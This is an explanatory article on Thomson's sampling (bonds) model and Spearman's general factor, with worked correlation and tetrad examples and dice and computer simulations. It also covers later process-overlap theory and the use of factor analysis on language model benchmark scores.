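# Thomson's sampling theory and the bonds model applied to language model skills

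## Why scores on different tests rise together

Thomson's sampling theory, or the bonds model, is one explanation of why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which is one of the oldest findings in psychology. Godfrey Thomson, a British educational psychologist, published it in 1916 to challenge Charles Spearman, who had attributed the pattern to a single general ability. The dispute has recently extended to language models, which also tend to be good or bad at many things at once. Nobody has settled whether this is because their skills share parts.

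### Correlation and the positive manifold

A correlation coefficient measures how closely two sets of scores move together. Suppose five pupils score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in French and, in the same order, 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5 in arithmetic. The average in each subject is 3. The calculation multiplies each pupil's difference from the French average by their difference from the arithmetic average. The first pupil gives (−2) × (−1) = 2, the last gives 2 × 2 = 4, and the five products add up to 8. Dividing by 10, the largest total possible for scores with this spread, gives a correlation of 0.8. Identical lists would give 1, and unrelated scores would give something near 0. The correlation would be negative if pupils who were good at French tended to do badly in arithmetic. The coefficient describes the group, so individual pupils can be exceptions. The second pupil, for example, scores higher than the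 first in French but lower in arithmetic.

The study that began the argument used schoolboys. Spearman (1904), in *General Intelligence*, took the class orders in four subjects at an English preparatory school, measured how small a difference in pitch each boy could hear, and added a ranking of the boys' musical talent. These are the correlations he observed:

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
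|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive. The boys' pitch discrimination correlated more strongly with their performance in classics (0.66) than in music (0.40), which is hard to explain by any special talent for sound.

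Psychologists use the term "positive manifold" for this pattern, in which scores on all the tests in a set correlate positively with one another. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation across a wide range of human ability tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, and cites reports of the same pattern in many cultures and in orangutans, dogs and deer. Some of the regularity comes from how psychologists select tests. *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), a polemical essay by a statistician, objects that they accept a new intelligence test when it correlates with the existing ones. The objection has less force against Spearman's table, since no school chose to teach French because marks in it correlated with marks in classics.

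### Spearman's two factors

Spearman concluded that dissimilar branches of intellectual work correlate because all of them depend, in different degrees, on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". Whatever else a subject requires is peculiar to that subject. In 1904 he put this in words and ratios. The explicit equation came later, and Spearman (1927), in *The Abilities of Man*, wrote it in a form that amounts to this:

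score on test *a* = (loading of *a* × *g*) + (weight × *s*ₐ)

Here *g* is the general factor, a single number for each person that stays the same across tests. The specific factor *s*ₐ belongs to test *a* alone and is independent of *g*. The loading is the correlation between the test and *g*, so a test with a loading of 0.9 measures *g* almost directly, while a test with a loading of 0.2 mostly measures its specific factor.

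The equation implies that the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings on *g*. When scores on each test have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is found by multiplying each person's two scores and averaging the results. Every term that contains a specific factor averages out to zero, because specific factors are independent of *g* and of one another, so only the product of the two loadings remains. Spearman illustrated the pattern with a made-up table of correlations among five tests, including 0.80 between the first and second and 0.48 between the second and third. All ten correlations in the table follow from the five loadings 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3.

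In Spearman's theory, if any four tests are split into two pairs, the correlation within one pair times the correlation within the other equals the product of all four loadings. Every split should therefore give the same product, apart from chance error. Spearman called the difference between two such products the tetrad difference. His data on schoolboys come close to the predicted value of zero. The correlation between classics and French times the correlation between English and mathematics is 0.83 × 0.64 = 0.53, and the other two ways of pairing those subjects give 0.52 and 0.47. The correlations come from at most thirty-three boys, so differences of that size could well be due to chance.

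Spearman's theory fit larger and more varied sets of tests less well. *g, a Statistical Myth* recounts that after researchers had allowed for *g*, the remaining correlations between tests were too large to be due to chance. Spearman knew of such cases from early on. Marks in Latin grammar and Latin translation correlated too strongly for his equation, and so did scores on two tests in which people crossed out letters on a printed page, every *a* in one and every *e* in the other. He treated these as exceptions among closely similar tasks. Later psychologists accounted for them by adding group factors, which run through some tests but not all, and kept a general factor to explain most of the correlations.

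### What factor analysis computes

Factor analysis is the family of methods that grew out of this work. It finds factors using only the table of correlations between tests. In the simplest case, with one factor, a computer chooses a loading for each test so that the products of pairs of loadings match the correlations as closely as possible. It can then estimate each test-taker's position on the factor as a weighted sum of that person's scores.

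Squaring a test's loading gives the share of its variance (the spread of its scores) associated with the factor. After correcting for measurement error, Spearman estimated that general intelligence correlated 0.86 with mathematics and 0.70 with music, so the shares are 74 and 49 per cent. Researchers usually report the average of these shares over all the tests. According to Ilić and Gignac, this average tends to be 40 to 50 per cent for the general factor in human tests.

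Many studies of language models use principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis. It finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the total spread as possible, including noise and whatever is peculiar to a single test, which factor analysis sets aside. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, objects that the components therefore fit the benchmarks at hand and carry over less well to new ones. For a first look at a table of strong positive correlations, the two methods usually give similar results.

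A single factor that accounts for half of the variance is not necessarily a discovery. *g, a Statistical Myth* describes a simulation in which a computer drew the correlations among five imaginary tests at random, requiring only that all of them be positive. Standard software then found a factor that accounted for 56 per cent of the variance, and the average over a thousand such draws was 47 per cent. If all the correlations in a table are positive, algebra guarantees a leading factor on which every test has a positive loading. The existence of such a factor therefore adds no information beyond the positive manifold. Vanishing tetrad differences are a more demanding condition, and they would have been better evidence for Spearman had they held up in large samples.

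### A summary or a cause

The term "general factor" can refer to a common cause of test scores or to a summary of them. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, illustrate the difference with thermometers and economic indices. If a set of mediocre thermometers is read in many places, a factor analysis of the readings will yield temperature, a real quantity that makes them all rise and fall. An economic index also summarises many numbers that move together, but a rise in the index doesn't cause any firm to prosper. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, calls the statistical regularity in test scores psychometric *g*, and a single capacity that would explain it psychological *g*.

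Spearman was more careful about the nature of *g* than his reputation suggests. He wrote that *g* is "not any concrete thing but only a value or magnitude", and that even a complete proof of its existence would give no indication of its nature. His favourite candidate was a kind of mental energy, but he discussed others, including attention and the blood supply of the brain.

The stability of *g* is the best evidence that it is more than an accident of one set of tests. Krakauer cites work in which general factors from independently constructed test batteries correlated above 0.95 with one another, and *g* also predicts school results and job performance. This is good evidence that *g* is a robust and useful summary of test scores, but weaker evidence that it reflects a single cause, since a sound economic index would also be stable and predictive even though it has many causes. A century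 of research has produced no agreement on what the single cause would be, and van der Maas and colleagues consider this the theory's main weakness.

Thomson explained the correlations without a single common cause. In *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor* (1916), he proposed that each test draws on several separate elements, which he later called bonds, and that two tests correlate when they share some bonds. No bond has to be involved in every test. He used sums of dice in place of test scores and produced a table of correlations that passed Spearman's checks for a general factor. He concluded only that the correlations Spearman had offered could not show whether general ability exists.

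### Language models as test-takers

The same calculation works when the test-takers are language models. Researchers put models in the rows of the table and benchmarks in the columns, in place of mental tests, so each cell holds one model's score on one benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, such as school mathematics questions or programming exercises. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) calls the analogy "mathematical (rather than cognitive)", which is right, because researchers can run a factor analysis on models without assuming that they think as people do.

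Language models' scores on different tests do correlate positively, a pattern called a positive manifold. The share of variance explained by the leading factor or component depends on the models and the tasks. It was 39 per cent in *CogBattery* (2026), 75 per cent in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), and 90 per cent in Krakauer's analysis of 19 models on five benchmarks. Drawing conclusions about shared parts from these figures is harder, because a population of models differs from a sample of people in ways that directly affect the correlations.

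Many models are near-copies of each other. Ilić and Gignac started from 3,862 models on Hugging Face, a public repository where developers upload hundreds of slightly altered versions of existing models. Counting each variant as a separate test-taker would be like testing one person several times under different names. They removed redundant entries in several passes, leaving 591 models, and found that stricter and looser selections gave very similar results. This suggests that duplicates had little effect on the results, but Krakauer lists other kinds of dependence that removing duplicates does not address. Developers build each model to improve on earlier ones, so a table that spans several years mixes old models that do badly on every test with new ones that do well on all of them. The models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text. Finally, developers know the benchmarks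 and work to raise their models' scores on them, and Spearman's schoolboys did nothing comparable, except perhaps cramming.

Model size is a further complication. Developers can make a model larger by giving it more parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and larger models do better on most benchmarks. Human test-takers have no equivalent that can be adjusted this way. Kearns argues that the effect of size is so strong that the leading factor is little more than a proxy for the number of parameters. A factor that tracks size summarizes the scores well, but it doesn't explain what a larger model has more of.

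Language models' scores on different tests could rise together for at least two reasons. The skills that benchmarks measure may share some subskills, which are the counterpart in a language model of Thomson's bonds. Or a common cause, such as more training compute (the amount of calculation that goes into training), may improve many subskills at once, whether or not the skills share any.

Spearman's Latin marks show how easily one can mistake a common cause for shared parts. He compared overlaps like the one between grammar and translation to the "common elements" that the psychologist Edward Thorndike and others had used to explain why practice at one task sometimes improves another. But he also noticed that some of the children had been learning Latin for longer than the rest and so did better at both grammar and translation, which alone would raise the correlation between the two.

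A teacher should expect different results under the two explanations. If grammar and translation share parts, a month of grammar drill should improve a pupil's translation as well. If the marks go together only because some pupils started Latin earlier, the drill should improve only grammar. Psychologists call the effect of training one skill on another transfer. Thomson's 1916 paper covers correlations but not transfer, so the step from shared parts to transfer is an inference. The same inference applies to language models. A developer who trains a model on mathematics may find that its programming improves, and one who tries to remove a dangerous skill may damage a harmless skill that depends on the same subskills. The correlation between two benchmarks can be 0.8 with or without shared subskills.

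## Thomson's sampling model

Spearman's evidence for a general factor was a pattern he called a hierarchy. In a perfect hierarchy, the correlations in any two columns of the table keep the same ratio all the way down. In his made-up table with loadings of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, for example, the first test correlates at 0.60, 0.30 and 0.30 with the last three, and the second test at 0.48, 0.24 and 0.24, four-fifths as much each time. A single general factor always produces a hierarchy if the tests share nothing else, and Spearman argued that no other arrangement was likely to produce one.

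He had considered the main alternative, that group factors alone cause the correlations. Suppose there are three group factors, each with its own few tests. Tests would then correlate highly within a group and hardly at all between groups, so the high correlations would form blocks along the diagonal of the table. Most pairs of columns would correlate negatively, because one column would be high where the other was low. Thomson noticed that this argument works only if the group factors never overlap. Tests *a*, *b* and *c* might share one factor and *c*, *d* and *e* another, so that *c* contains both. If enough factors overlap like this, the blocks disappear. Thomson set out to show that the resulting table can look like a hierarchy.

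### Ten tests made of dice

Thomson used dice to avoid arguments about psychology, and he warned that mental factors, if they exist, need not add up as dice do. He started from a known demonstration in which someone throws a handful of dice, notes the total, rethrows half of them and notes the new total of all the dice. Over many repetitions, the two totals have a correlation of one half, because half the dice are left unchanged between them.

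Thomson extended the rule to totals with different numbers of dice:

correlation = overlap / √(*n*₁ × *n*₂)

*n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of dice in the two totals, and the overlap is the number of dice that count in both. The formula depends on the dice falling independently. If one die has variance *v*, a total of *n*₁ dice has variance *n*₁ × *v*, and likewise for *n*₂. The totals vary together only through the dice they share, so their covariance (the average product of their differences from their means) is the overlap times *v*. The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, the square roots of the variances, so *v* cancels.

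He then designed ten imaginary tests that drew on 145 dice between them. Of these dice, 109 counted in one test only. The other 36 counted in several tests, most of them in two, three or four, and none in more than five. Test *d* had 20 dice and test *e* had 21, with five in common, so their correlation is

5 / √(20 × 21) = 5 / 20.49 = 0.244

The other correlations are derived in the same way. They range from 0.867 to 0.034 and, apart from a few ties, fall steadily towards the bottom right corner of the table, as they should in a hierarchy.

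For comparison, Thomson calculated the correlations for ten tests that did have a general factor. Nineteen dice counted in every test, and each test also had its own dice, for a total of 20 to 1,500 per test. Test *d* had 50 dice and test *e* had 130, so their correlation was 19 / √(50 × 130) = 0.236, compared with 0.244 without a general factor. Across the whole table, the two sets of correlations differed by only 0.016 on average. Thomson estimated that an experimenter would need more than a thousand test-takers even to begin guessing which arrangement had produced a set of results.

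To imitate a real experiment, Thomson and his students threw all 145 dice 36 times. Each throw gave ten totals, which stood for one boy's marks in ten tests. The correlations differed from their theoretical values, as they would in a real class of that size. Tests *a* and *b* correlated at 0.823, compared with a theoretical 0.867, and a few of the weakest correlations were slightly negative.

Thomson then applied Spearman's own criterion, the correlation between columns of the table after a correction for chance error, which should be 1 if there is a general factor. Spearman admitted only columns whose correlations were large enough to be informative. Four pairs of columns qualified, and their corrected correlations were 1.04, 1.00, 1.01 and 1.11 (the correction can push the result above 1). A stricter version of the criterion gave an average of 1.01. By Spearman's rules, the dice contained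 a general factor, even though no die counted in more than half of the tests. Thomson had only 36 cases, but he pointed out that most of the studies on Spearman's list had no more.

### From a chosen arrangement to chance

Spearman replied that Thomson had chosen the overlaps by hand. Thomson agreed that his was "of course not a random arrangement", but said that this didn't matter. He claimed that Spearman's criterion would wrongly accept this arrangement and many others like it. This is a sound criticism of the criterion. Spearman's reply still had some force, because many experimenters had found hierarchies. If only a rare and carefully chosen set of overlaps could produce one, a general factor would remain the more likely explanation.

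*A Sampling Theory of Ability*, a chapter in the textbook Thomson wrote with the psychologist William Brown, describes how he tested this. In November and December 1918 he ran new dice trials with random overlaps. These also produced hierarchical order, and the criterion again appeared to prove that a general factor was present. Thomson's 1919 Royal Society paper, *On the cause of hierarchical order among the correlation coefficients*, discusses mental tests only in its opening paragraphs, then treats hierarchical order as a general question in probability. By 1920 he was calling hierarchical order "the natural order to be found among any set of correlation coefficients" if chance governs the bonds behind them. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, a commentary that takes Spearman's side, quotes the remark as evidence that Thomson's claims had grown since 1916.

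The model had reached its mature form by 1951. In *The Factorial Analysis of Human Ability*, Thomson imagines a pool of *N* bonds that a mind can form. He leaves open what a bond is physically, though he suspects a connection with nerve cells. Each test draws on a fraction *p* of the pool, which he calls the test's richness. A test with a richness of 0.5 uses half the bonds, chosen at random.

The expected correlation between two tests follows in two steps. Any given bond has a probability *p*₁ of belonging to the first test and *p*₂ of belonging to the second, so the probability that it belongs to both is *p*₁ × *p*₂. In a pool of *N* bonds the expected overlap is therefore *N* × *p*₁ × *p*₂. The tests themselves contain *N* × *p*₁ and *N* × *p*₂ bonds. Putting these numbers into the dice formula gives

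expected correlation = *Np*₁*p*₂ / √(*Np*₁ × *Np*₂) = √(*p*₁*p*₂)

The size of the pool cancels out, so the expected correlation depends only on the richness of the two tests. It is the product of √*p*₁ and √*p*₂, which take the place of the two loadings in Spearman's theory. A test of richness *p* therefore behaves as if it had a loading of √*p* on a general factor, even though the model contains no such factor. In Thomson's algebra *p* is the loading squared, although Tredoux at one point calls *p* itself the loading. A test with a loading of 0.7 would thus draw on 49 per cent of the pool.

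The model also accounts for the positive manifold. Two tests can't share fewer than zero bonds, so no expected correlation can be negative. This assumes, as with the dice, that a bond which raises the score on one test never lowers the score on another.

Thomson fixed the number of bonds in each test and chose the bonds at random. The mathematics is easier if a weighted coin toss decides whether a test includes each bond, so that the number also varies a little. According to *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), a notebook page by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, the two versions are nearly equivalent when the pool of bonds is large.

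### One table of correlations, two accounts

Thomson worked through an example with 108 bonds and four tests, which use 90, 72, 54 and 36 of them. The first two tests have a richness (the fraction of all bonds used) of 5/6 and 4/6, so they should share 5/6 × 4/6 × 108 = 60 bonds. Their correlation is then 60 / √(90 × 72) = 0.745. Only ten of the 108 bonds are likely to be used in all four tests.

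Spearman's theory gives exactly the same correlations with one general factor, *g*, and four specific factors. The two theories differ in how much of each test is unique to it. In Spearman's theory, the unique part is the share of the variance that comes from the test's specific factor rather than from *g*. In Thomson's, it is the test's exclusive share, the fraction of its bonds that none of the other three tests uses.

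| Test | Bonds used | Richness *p* | Loading √*p* | Specific share (Spearman) | Exclusive share (Thomson) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 17% | 11% |
| 2 | 72 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 33% | 6% |
| 3 | 54 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 50% | 4% |
| 4 | 36 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 67% | 3% |

The difference is greatest for test 4. It has the weakest correlations, so Spearman's theory attributes two-thirds of its variance to a specific factor. In the sampling model, its correlations are weak because it uses few bonds, only 36, and the other tests probably use all but one of them. Across the four tests, specific factors account for 42 per cent of the variance in Spearman's theory, while bonds used by only one test account for 6 per cent in Thomson's.

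Thomson considered this the weak side of factor theories. He argued that they make the specific factors as large as possible by using as few common factors as possible, and that nobody had shown the mind contains such large specific factors. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't favour his figures over Spearman's. Many other patterns of overlap would also reproduce the table, and he gives one with six common factors, none of them general, in which the specific share is 8 per cent. The correlations therefore don't determine how much of a test is specific to it, which anyone who wanted to change performance on test 4 without affecting the others would need to know.

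### Why the tetrad differences tend to zero

Writing *r*₁₃ for the correlation between tests 1 and 3, and so on, one of Spearman's tetrad differences for four tests is

*r*₁₃ × *r*₂₄ − *r*₁₄ × *r*₂₃

In the 108-bond example, the tetrad difference is 0.645 × 0.471 − 0.527 × 0.577, or 0.304 − 0.304, which is zero. It is zero for any values of richness, because the expected correlation between tests *i* and *j* is √(*p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ) and each product includes all four tests once, so both products equal √(*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃*p*₄). Tests that draw their bonds at random should therefore have tetrad differences close to zero, even without a general factor.

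These are expected values, and a single random draw can differ from them, especially when the pool is small. Suppose the mind has only six bonds, and one test uses five of them while another uses two. The tests must share either one bond or two, so their correlation is either 0.32 or 0.63, and never the expected value of 0.53.

Thomson worked out how much this scatter affects tetrad differences. He took the mind with six bonds, gave it four tests that used five, four, three and two of them, and went through all 78 possible patterns of overlap, some more probable than others. The tetrad differences averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 0.20, which is too wide a scatter to look like Spearman's results. He then doubled the number of bonds to twelve, with tests that used ten, eight, six and four. This required calculating 1,078,110 cases. The average was again zero, and the standard deviation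 fell to about 0.13.

Thomson cites a general proof by Mackie that the variance of the tetrad differences shrinks in proportion to 1/(*N* − 1) as the pool grows. By that rule, a thousand bonds would bring the standard deviation in this example down to about 0.014. The chance errors in an ordinary psychological experiment would make this hard to distinguish from zero. Thomson thought the true number of bonds must be far larger than twelve, so in his view near-zero tetrad differences needed no psychological explanation.

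Chance alone does not produce the result. Some tests must be richer than others, because otherwise every pair would have the same expected correlation. The model doesn't explain where those differences come from, which is one of Tredoux's main complaints. The result also depends on three conditions that Thomson states: a bond must take part in a test fully or not at all, any bond must be free to combine with any other, and the tests must be roughly a random sample of all possible tests.

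Thomson concluded from the second condition that the mind has very little structure if tetrad differences are close to zero. He contrasted it with the body, which has organs. Body measurements have to be of parts such as legs, skulls and chests, and they form a hierarchy less readily than test scores do. A psychologist, however, can design a test that draws on almost any combination of bonds. On this view, a perfect hierarchy would show that bonds have no fixed connections with one another, and departures from it would show where connections exist. This inference depends on the sampling model, since in Spearman's theory a perfect hierarchy shows that the mind has a general factor.

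### A simulation with 2,766 abilities

In 2007 Shalizi, who also wrote *g, a Statistical Myth*, simulated the model at a realistic size. He used eleven tests, the number in a widely used adult intelligence scale, and a pool of 500 abilities, his term for bonds. For each test the computer drew a random number between 1 and 500 and took that many abilities from the pool. It then drew a second number in the same range and gave the test that many abilities of its own. The first run produced 2,766 abilities, all independent and equally variable. The program gave each of a thousand simulated people a random value for every ability. A person's score on a test was the sum of the relevant values plus a little noise.

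Only three abilities contributed to all eleven tests, and even the smallest test drew on 232 abilities, so those three had little influence on any score. Factor analysis nevertheless found a single factor that accounted for 47.8 per cent of the variance. Every test had a positive loading on it, from 0.42 to 0.96. A standard statistical check of whether one factor is enough to explain the correlations gave no reason to add another.

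Thomson's overlap formula predicts these results closely. Two tests that use *s*₁ and *s*₂ abilities from the pool will share *s*₁ × *s*₂ / 500 on average. A test that uses *s* abilities from the pool and *t* in total, including its own, should have a loading of *s* / √(500 × *t*). The first test used 478 abilities from the pool and 28 of its own, so its predicted loading is 0.95, and its loading in the simulation was 0.955. The fifth used 229 from the pool and 473 of its own, so its predicted loading is 0.39, and its loading in the simulation was 0.416. The average of the eleven squared predicted loadings is 47.7 per cent, almost exactly the share of variance that Shalizi reported.

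By chance, the tests in the first run took an average of 343 abilities from the pool and had only 206 of their own, although the two numbers should be equal in the long run. When Shalizi repeated the procedure a thousand times, with new draws each time, the factor described an average of 29.0 per cent of the variance, with a standard deviation of 6.6 percentage points. The formula gives an average of 29.5 per cent over all possible draws.

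The percentage therefore depends on how many of a test's abilities come from the common pool. Changing the ranges of the simulation's two random numbers raises or lowers it, and it can easily reach the 40 to 50 per cent typical of human tests. A general factor of that size is compatible with thousands of independent causes, but it isn't evidence for them.

Shalizi did not offer the simulation as a serious picture of how people think. He thought its biggest problem was that a single factor fits the results too well. Real batteries of intelligence tests fail the statistical check that his simulated tests passed. He suggested dropping the assumption that every test samples the pool evenly.

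Thomson had already allowed for this by dividing the mind into sub-pools. Tests that involve words might take most of their bonds from a verbal sub-pool. They would then share more bonds with one another than expected by chance, and factor analysis would show a verbal factor in addition to the general one. Sub-pools could also explain why Spearman's two Latin tests correlated too strongly for his theory. Thomson thought that education and occupation create much of this structure, and noted that experimenters tended to need more factors for adults than for children.

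Sub-pools also helped Thomson address an awkward implication of the formula. Two equally rich tests have an expected correlation equal to their richness, so two intelligence tests that correlate at 0.75 would each have to use three-quarters of all the bonds in the mind. He answered that similar tests may draw on the same limited region and need only use three-quarters of the bonds there. This makes richness harder to interpret. A loading of 0.7 still means that a test uses about half of some pool, but we can't tell from the correlations how much of the mind that pool includes.

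### What the argument proves

Thomson's dice show that a hierarchy of correlations between tests, however regular, does not establish that a single general ability produces it. The hand-built arrangement of 1916 was enough to refute that inference, and the random trials and algebra then showed that the result did not require an unusual arrangement. Shalizi's notebook page states the mathematical result more strongly. The correlations from a sampling model can, with probability as high as one likes, come as close as one likes to those from a factor model, so collecting more correlations will not decide between the two.

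Thomson's argument does not support the conclusion that general ability is a fiction. In 1916 he warned against "hastily and illogically" drawing that conclusion, and wrote that the existence of general ability was an entirely open question as far as the mathematics went. He did not prove that minds consist of bonds either. If the two theories predict the same correlations, a table of correlations supports his theory no more than Spearman's.

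Thomson came to prefer his own theory, partly because Spearman's required large specific factors. By 1951 he held that the two theories were mathematically interchangeable but could not both be real. Even then he did not reject *g*. He thought that people, like tests, are samples, and that each person has some of the possible bonds and lacks others. He suggested that if the tests are varied enough, *g* indicates how many bonds a person has in total. In his 1916 paper he had allowed that evidence other than correlations might decide whether a general factor exists, but he left such evidence out to avoid confusing the issue.

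## Later models of shared mental elements

Thomson could leave the nature of a bond open because his case against Spearman was arithmetical. Later psychologists who took up the idea wanted to describe actual minds. Their models differ in what the elements are, whether they vary independently of one another from person to person, how a test samples them, and how they combine into a score.

Thomson's bonds vary independently, and a test's score is the sum of a random sample of them, so tests correlate only through the bonds they share. In the later models, tests can correlate strongly without sharing any element, and an element essential to both tests can add nothing to their correlation.

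### Learned connections and nerve cells

Edward Thorndike, who had explained transfer by the elements two tasks share, was more specific than Thomson about what a bond is. He meant a learned connection between a situation and a response, such as seeing "7 × 8" and thinking of 56. In the 1920s he and his co-workers argued that abstract reasoning requires the same kind of connections as simple association, but many more of them. On this view, a more intelligent person has more connections. Eysenck (1987) treats the two men's ideas as a single "Thorndike-Thomson theory of bonds".

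In Thomson's basic model, having one bond doesn't make a person any more likely to have another. Thorndike's connections are less independent because children learn them in batches. A child who knows 7 × 8 probably learned 7 × 9 in the same week. Thomson's later sub-pools, which he attributed largely to education and occupation, are closer to Thorndike's picture.

In 1972 the statistician A. E. Maxwell interpreted Thomson's model in neural terms, as Thomson had hinted one could. If the elements are nerve cells, the pool contains billions of them, but the assumption that they are independent is harder to defend, because nerve cells work in connected groups.

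Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009), in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*, argued that the model can compete with Spearman's on equal terms, both statistically and biologically. The biological claim is the weaker of the two. In *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model*, Shalizi recommends the article but calls its authors "shockingly naive" about interpreting brain scans.

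Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013), in *Measuring mental capacity*, then fitted the model to two data sets and released software for others to use. They use a person's test scores to estimate what they call the power, or mental capacity, of the brain, which is analogous but not equivalent to Spearman's *g*.

Thomson's example with 108 bonds roughly shows how scores could measure capacity. Suppose a person has formed 81 of the bonds, or three-quarters, and earns a point for each of them that a test uses. The expected score is 67.5 on the test that uses 90 bonds and 27 on the test that uses 36. Dividing either score by the number of bonds its test uses suggests that the person has about three-quarters of the pool. The 90-bond test gives the better estimate because its result varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, compared with 6 for the 36-bond test.

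Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary also let the brain make several "passes" through the test items. When one factor is not enough, factor analysts normally add another to represent a further dimension of ability. An additional pass instead represents a further characteristic of the items.

Finally, they point out that people need not all have the same number of bonds, as Spearman seems to have thought the model required. If each person had each of 10,000 bonds with a probability of one half, independently of the others, about 95 per cent of people would have between 4,900 and 5,100 bonds. If people differ by much more than that, the bonds are not independent, and those who have one must be more likely to have others. Something like health or schooling would have to make many bonds more likely at once, and two tests with no bonds in common would also correlate. A bonds model with large differences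 in capacity therefore includes a common cause of bonds as well as overlap between tests.

### Process overlap theory

*Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) replaced Thomson's unspecified bonds with mental processes that psychologists study in the laboratory. Some are specialised, such as those for handling words or picturing objects in space. Others are executive processes, which control attention by keeping a goal in mind, updating what a person is remembering, or suppressing a tempting wrong answer. Verbal tests use verbal processes and spatial tests use spatial ones, but both use executive processes. The processes a test uses are therefore far from a random selection. Executive processes overlap with specialised ones more often than specialised ones overlap with each other, and this is enough to make all the tests correlate.

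Kovacs and Conway take much of their evidence from working memory, the system that holds information in mind while a person does something else. In a simple span test, people hear a list of words or digits and repeat it. In a complex span test, they might read sentences aloud and then recall the last word of each. The added task requires control of attention. Scores on verbal and spatial complex span tests correlate much more strongly than scores on verbal and spatial simple span tests. Because researchers deliberately add this demand to both tests, the result is better evidence of a shared element than a correlation between two unmodified tests.

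The content of a test can be a poor guide to the mental processes it requires. Kovacs and Conway give the example of a question that asks for the next number after 2, 4 and 8, with 9, 12, 14 and 20 as the options. The obvious answer, 16, is not an option, so the test-taker has to suppress it and look for another rule. The gaps between the numbers could grow by two each time, which gives 14. Psychologists usually classify this kind of test as numerical, but it correlates strongly with puzzles in which people complete a pattern of shapes. Kovacs and Conway attribute this correlation to a shared need for inductive reasoning and inhibition.

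Kovacs and Conway reject the view that executive processes are general intelligence under a new name, because there are several such processes, and tests designed to measure them often correlate only weakly with one another. Different pairs of tests may share different executive processes, with no single process common to all the tests. On their account, *g* only summarises test scores, whereas narrower abilities, such as verbal and spatial ability, cause those scores.

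The theory also changes what a high loading means. In Thomson's model, a test has a high loading on the general factor because it uses a large share of the pool, yet some apparently narrow tests have high loadings. Digit span is also hard for his model to explain. Repeating digits backwards looks almost the same as repeating them forwards, but the two tests correlate only modestly and the backward version has the higher loading. This makes sense if loadings depend on executive processes, because reversing the list requires more control than reciting it.

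Brain damage is another reason to doubt random sampling. Some injuries impair spatial abilities and leave verbal ones intact, or the reverse. If every test drew its bonds from all over the brain, an injury should cause more general harm. Kovacs and Conway cite a study of patients in which damage to particular frontal and parietal regions predicted a loss of 6.5 points of fluid IQ, a measure of reasoning with unfamiliar problems, while the same amount of damage elsewhere predicted a loss of one point. In process overlap theory, the location of an injury matters more than its size because executive processes depend mainly on those regions.

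### When every component is needed

Process overlap theory differs most from Thomson's theory in how elements combine. Thomson's bonds add up, so a person who lacks some of them can compensate with others. In process overlap theory, a strength can make up for a weakness only within the same domain, meaning a group of related processes such as verbal or executive processes. For example, strong verbal processes cannot make up for an executive failure such as losing track of the instructions.

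Kovacs and Conway express this in a formula for the probability that a person answers one item correctly:

probability = ∏ₗ [*e*^(*z*ₗ) / (1 + *e*^(*z*ₗ))], where *z*ₗ = Σₘ *a*ₗ(Θₗₘ − *b*ₗ)

Θₗₘ is the person's level on process *m* in domain *l*. The difficulty of the item's demand on that domain is *b*ₗ, and *a*ₗ determines how sharply the item separates stronger from weaker people. The sum Σ runs over the processes within a domain, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The fraction turns the total *z*ₗ into a probability of meeting that domain's demands, which is 0.5 when the total is 0, about 0.95 when it is 3 and about 0.05 when it is −3. The product ∏ multiplies the probabilities for all the domains, as if each were a separate requirement.

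If an item has one executive and one verbal hurdle, a person with a total of 0 in each domain has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of answering correctly. A person with an excellent verbal total of 3 and a poor executive total of −3 has a probability of 0.95 × 0.05, or a little under 0.05. Both people have the same overall total, so a model that added the two domains would give them the same chance.

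Multiplication also changes which differences between people matter. The next table applies the formula to two people with average verbal processes, one weak and one strong in executive processes. It gives each person's chance of success now and after a one-unit gain in either domain.

| Executive total | Verbal total | Chance now | With one more executive unit | With one more verbal unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
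| −2 | 0 | 6% | 13% | 9% |
| +2 | 0 | 44% | 48% | 64% |

The person with weak executive processes gains more from an executive improvement, and the other person gains far more from a verbal one. In a group like the first person, scores mostly reflect differences in executive processes, which affect both verbal and spatial tests, so the tests correlate strongly. In a group like the second, differences in specialised processes affect scores more, so the correlations are weaker. This matches an observation dating back to Spearman that *g* explains more of the variance among people of lower ability. Thomson's basic model predicts no such difference.

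Experiments on "goal neglect" give some support to the idea of an executive hurdle. People watch two streams of letters and digits, read aloud the letters from one stream, and switch streams when a particular symbol appears. Some of them ignore the symbol even though they can repeat the instructions correctly afterwards. The psychologist John Duncan found this in almost everyone with a fluid IQ below 85 and almost no one above 100. When an experimenter pointed out the mistake after each trial, the people who had ignored the symbol performed normally. They had understood the task but failed to keep its goal active.

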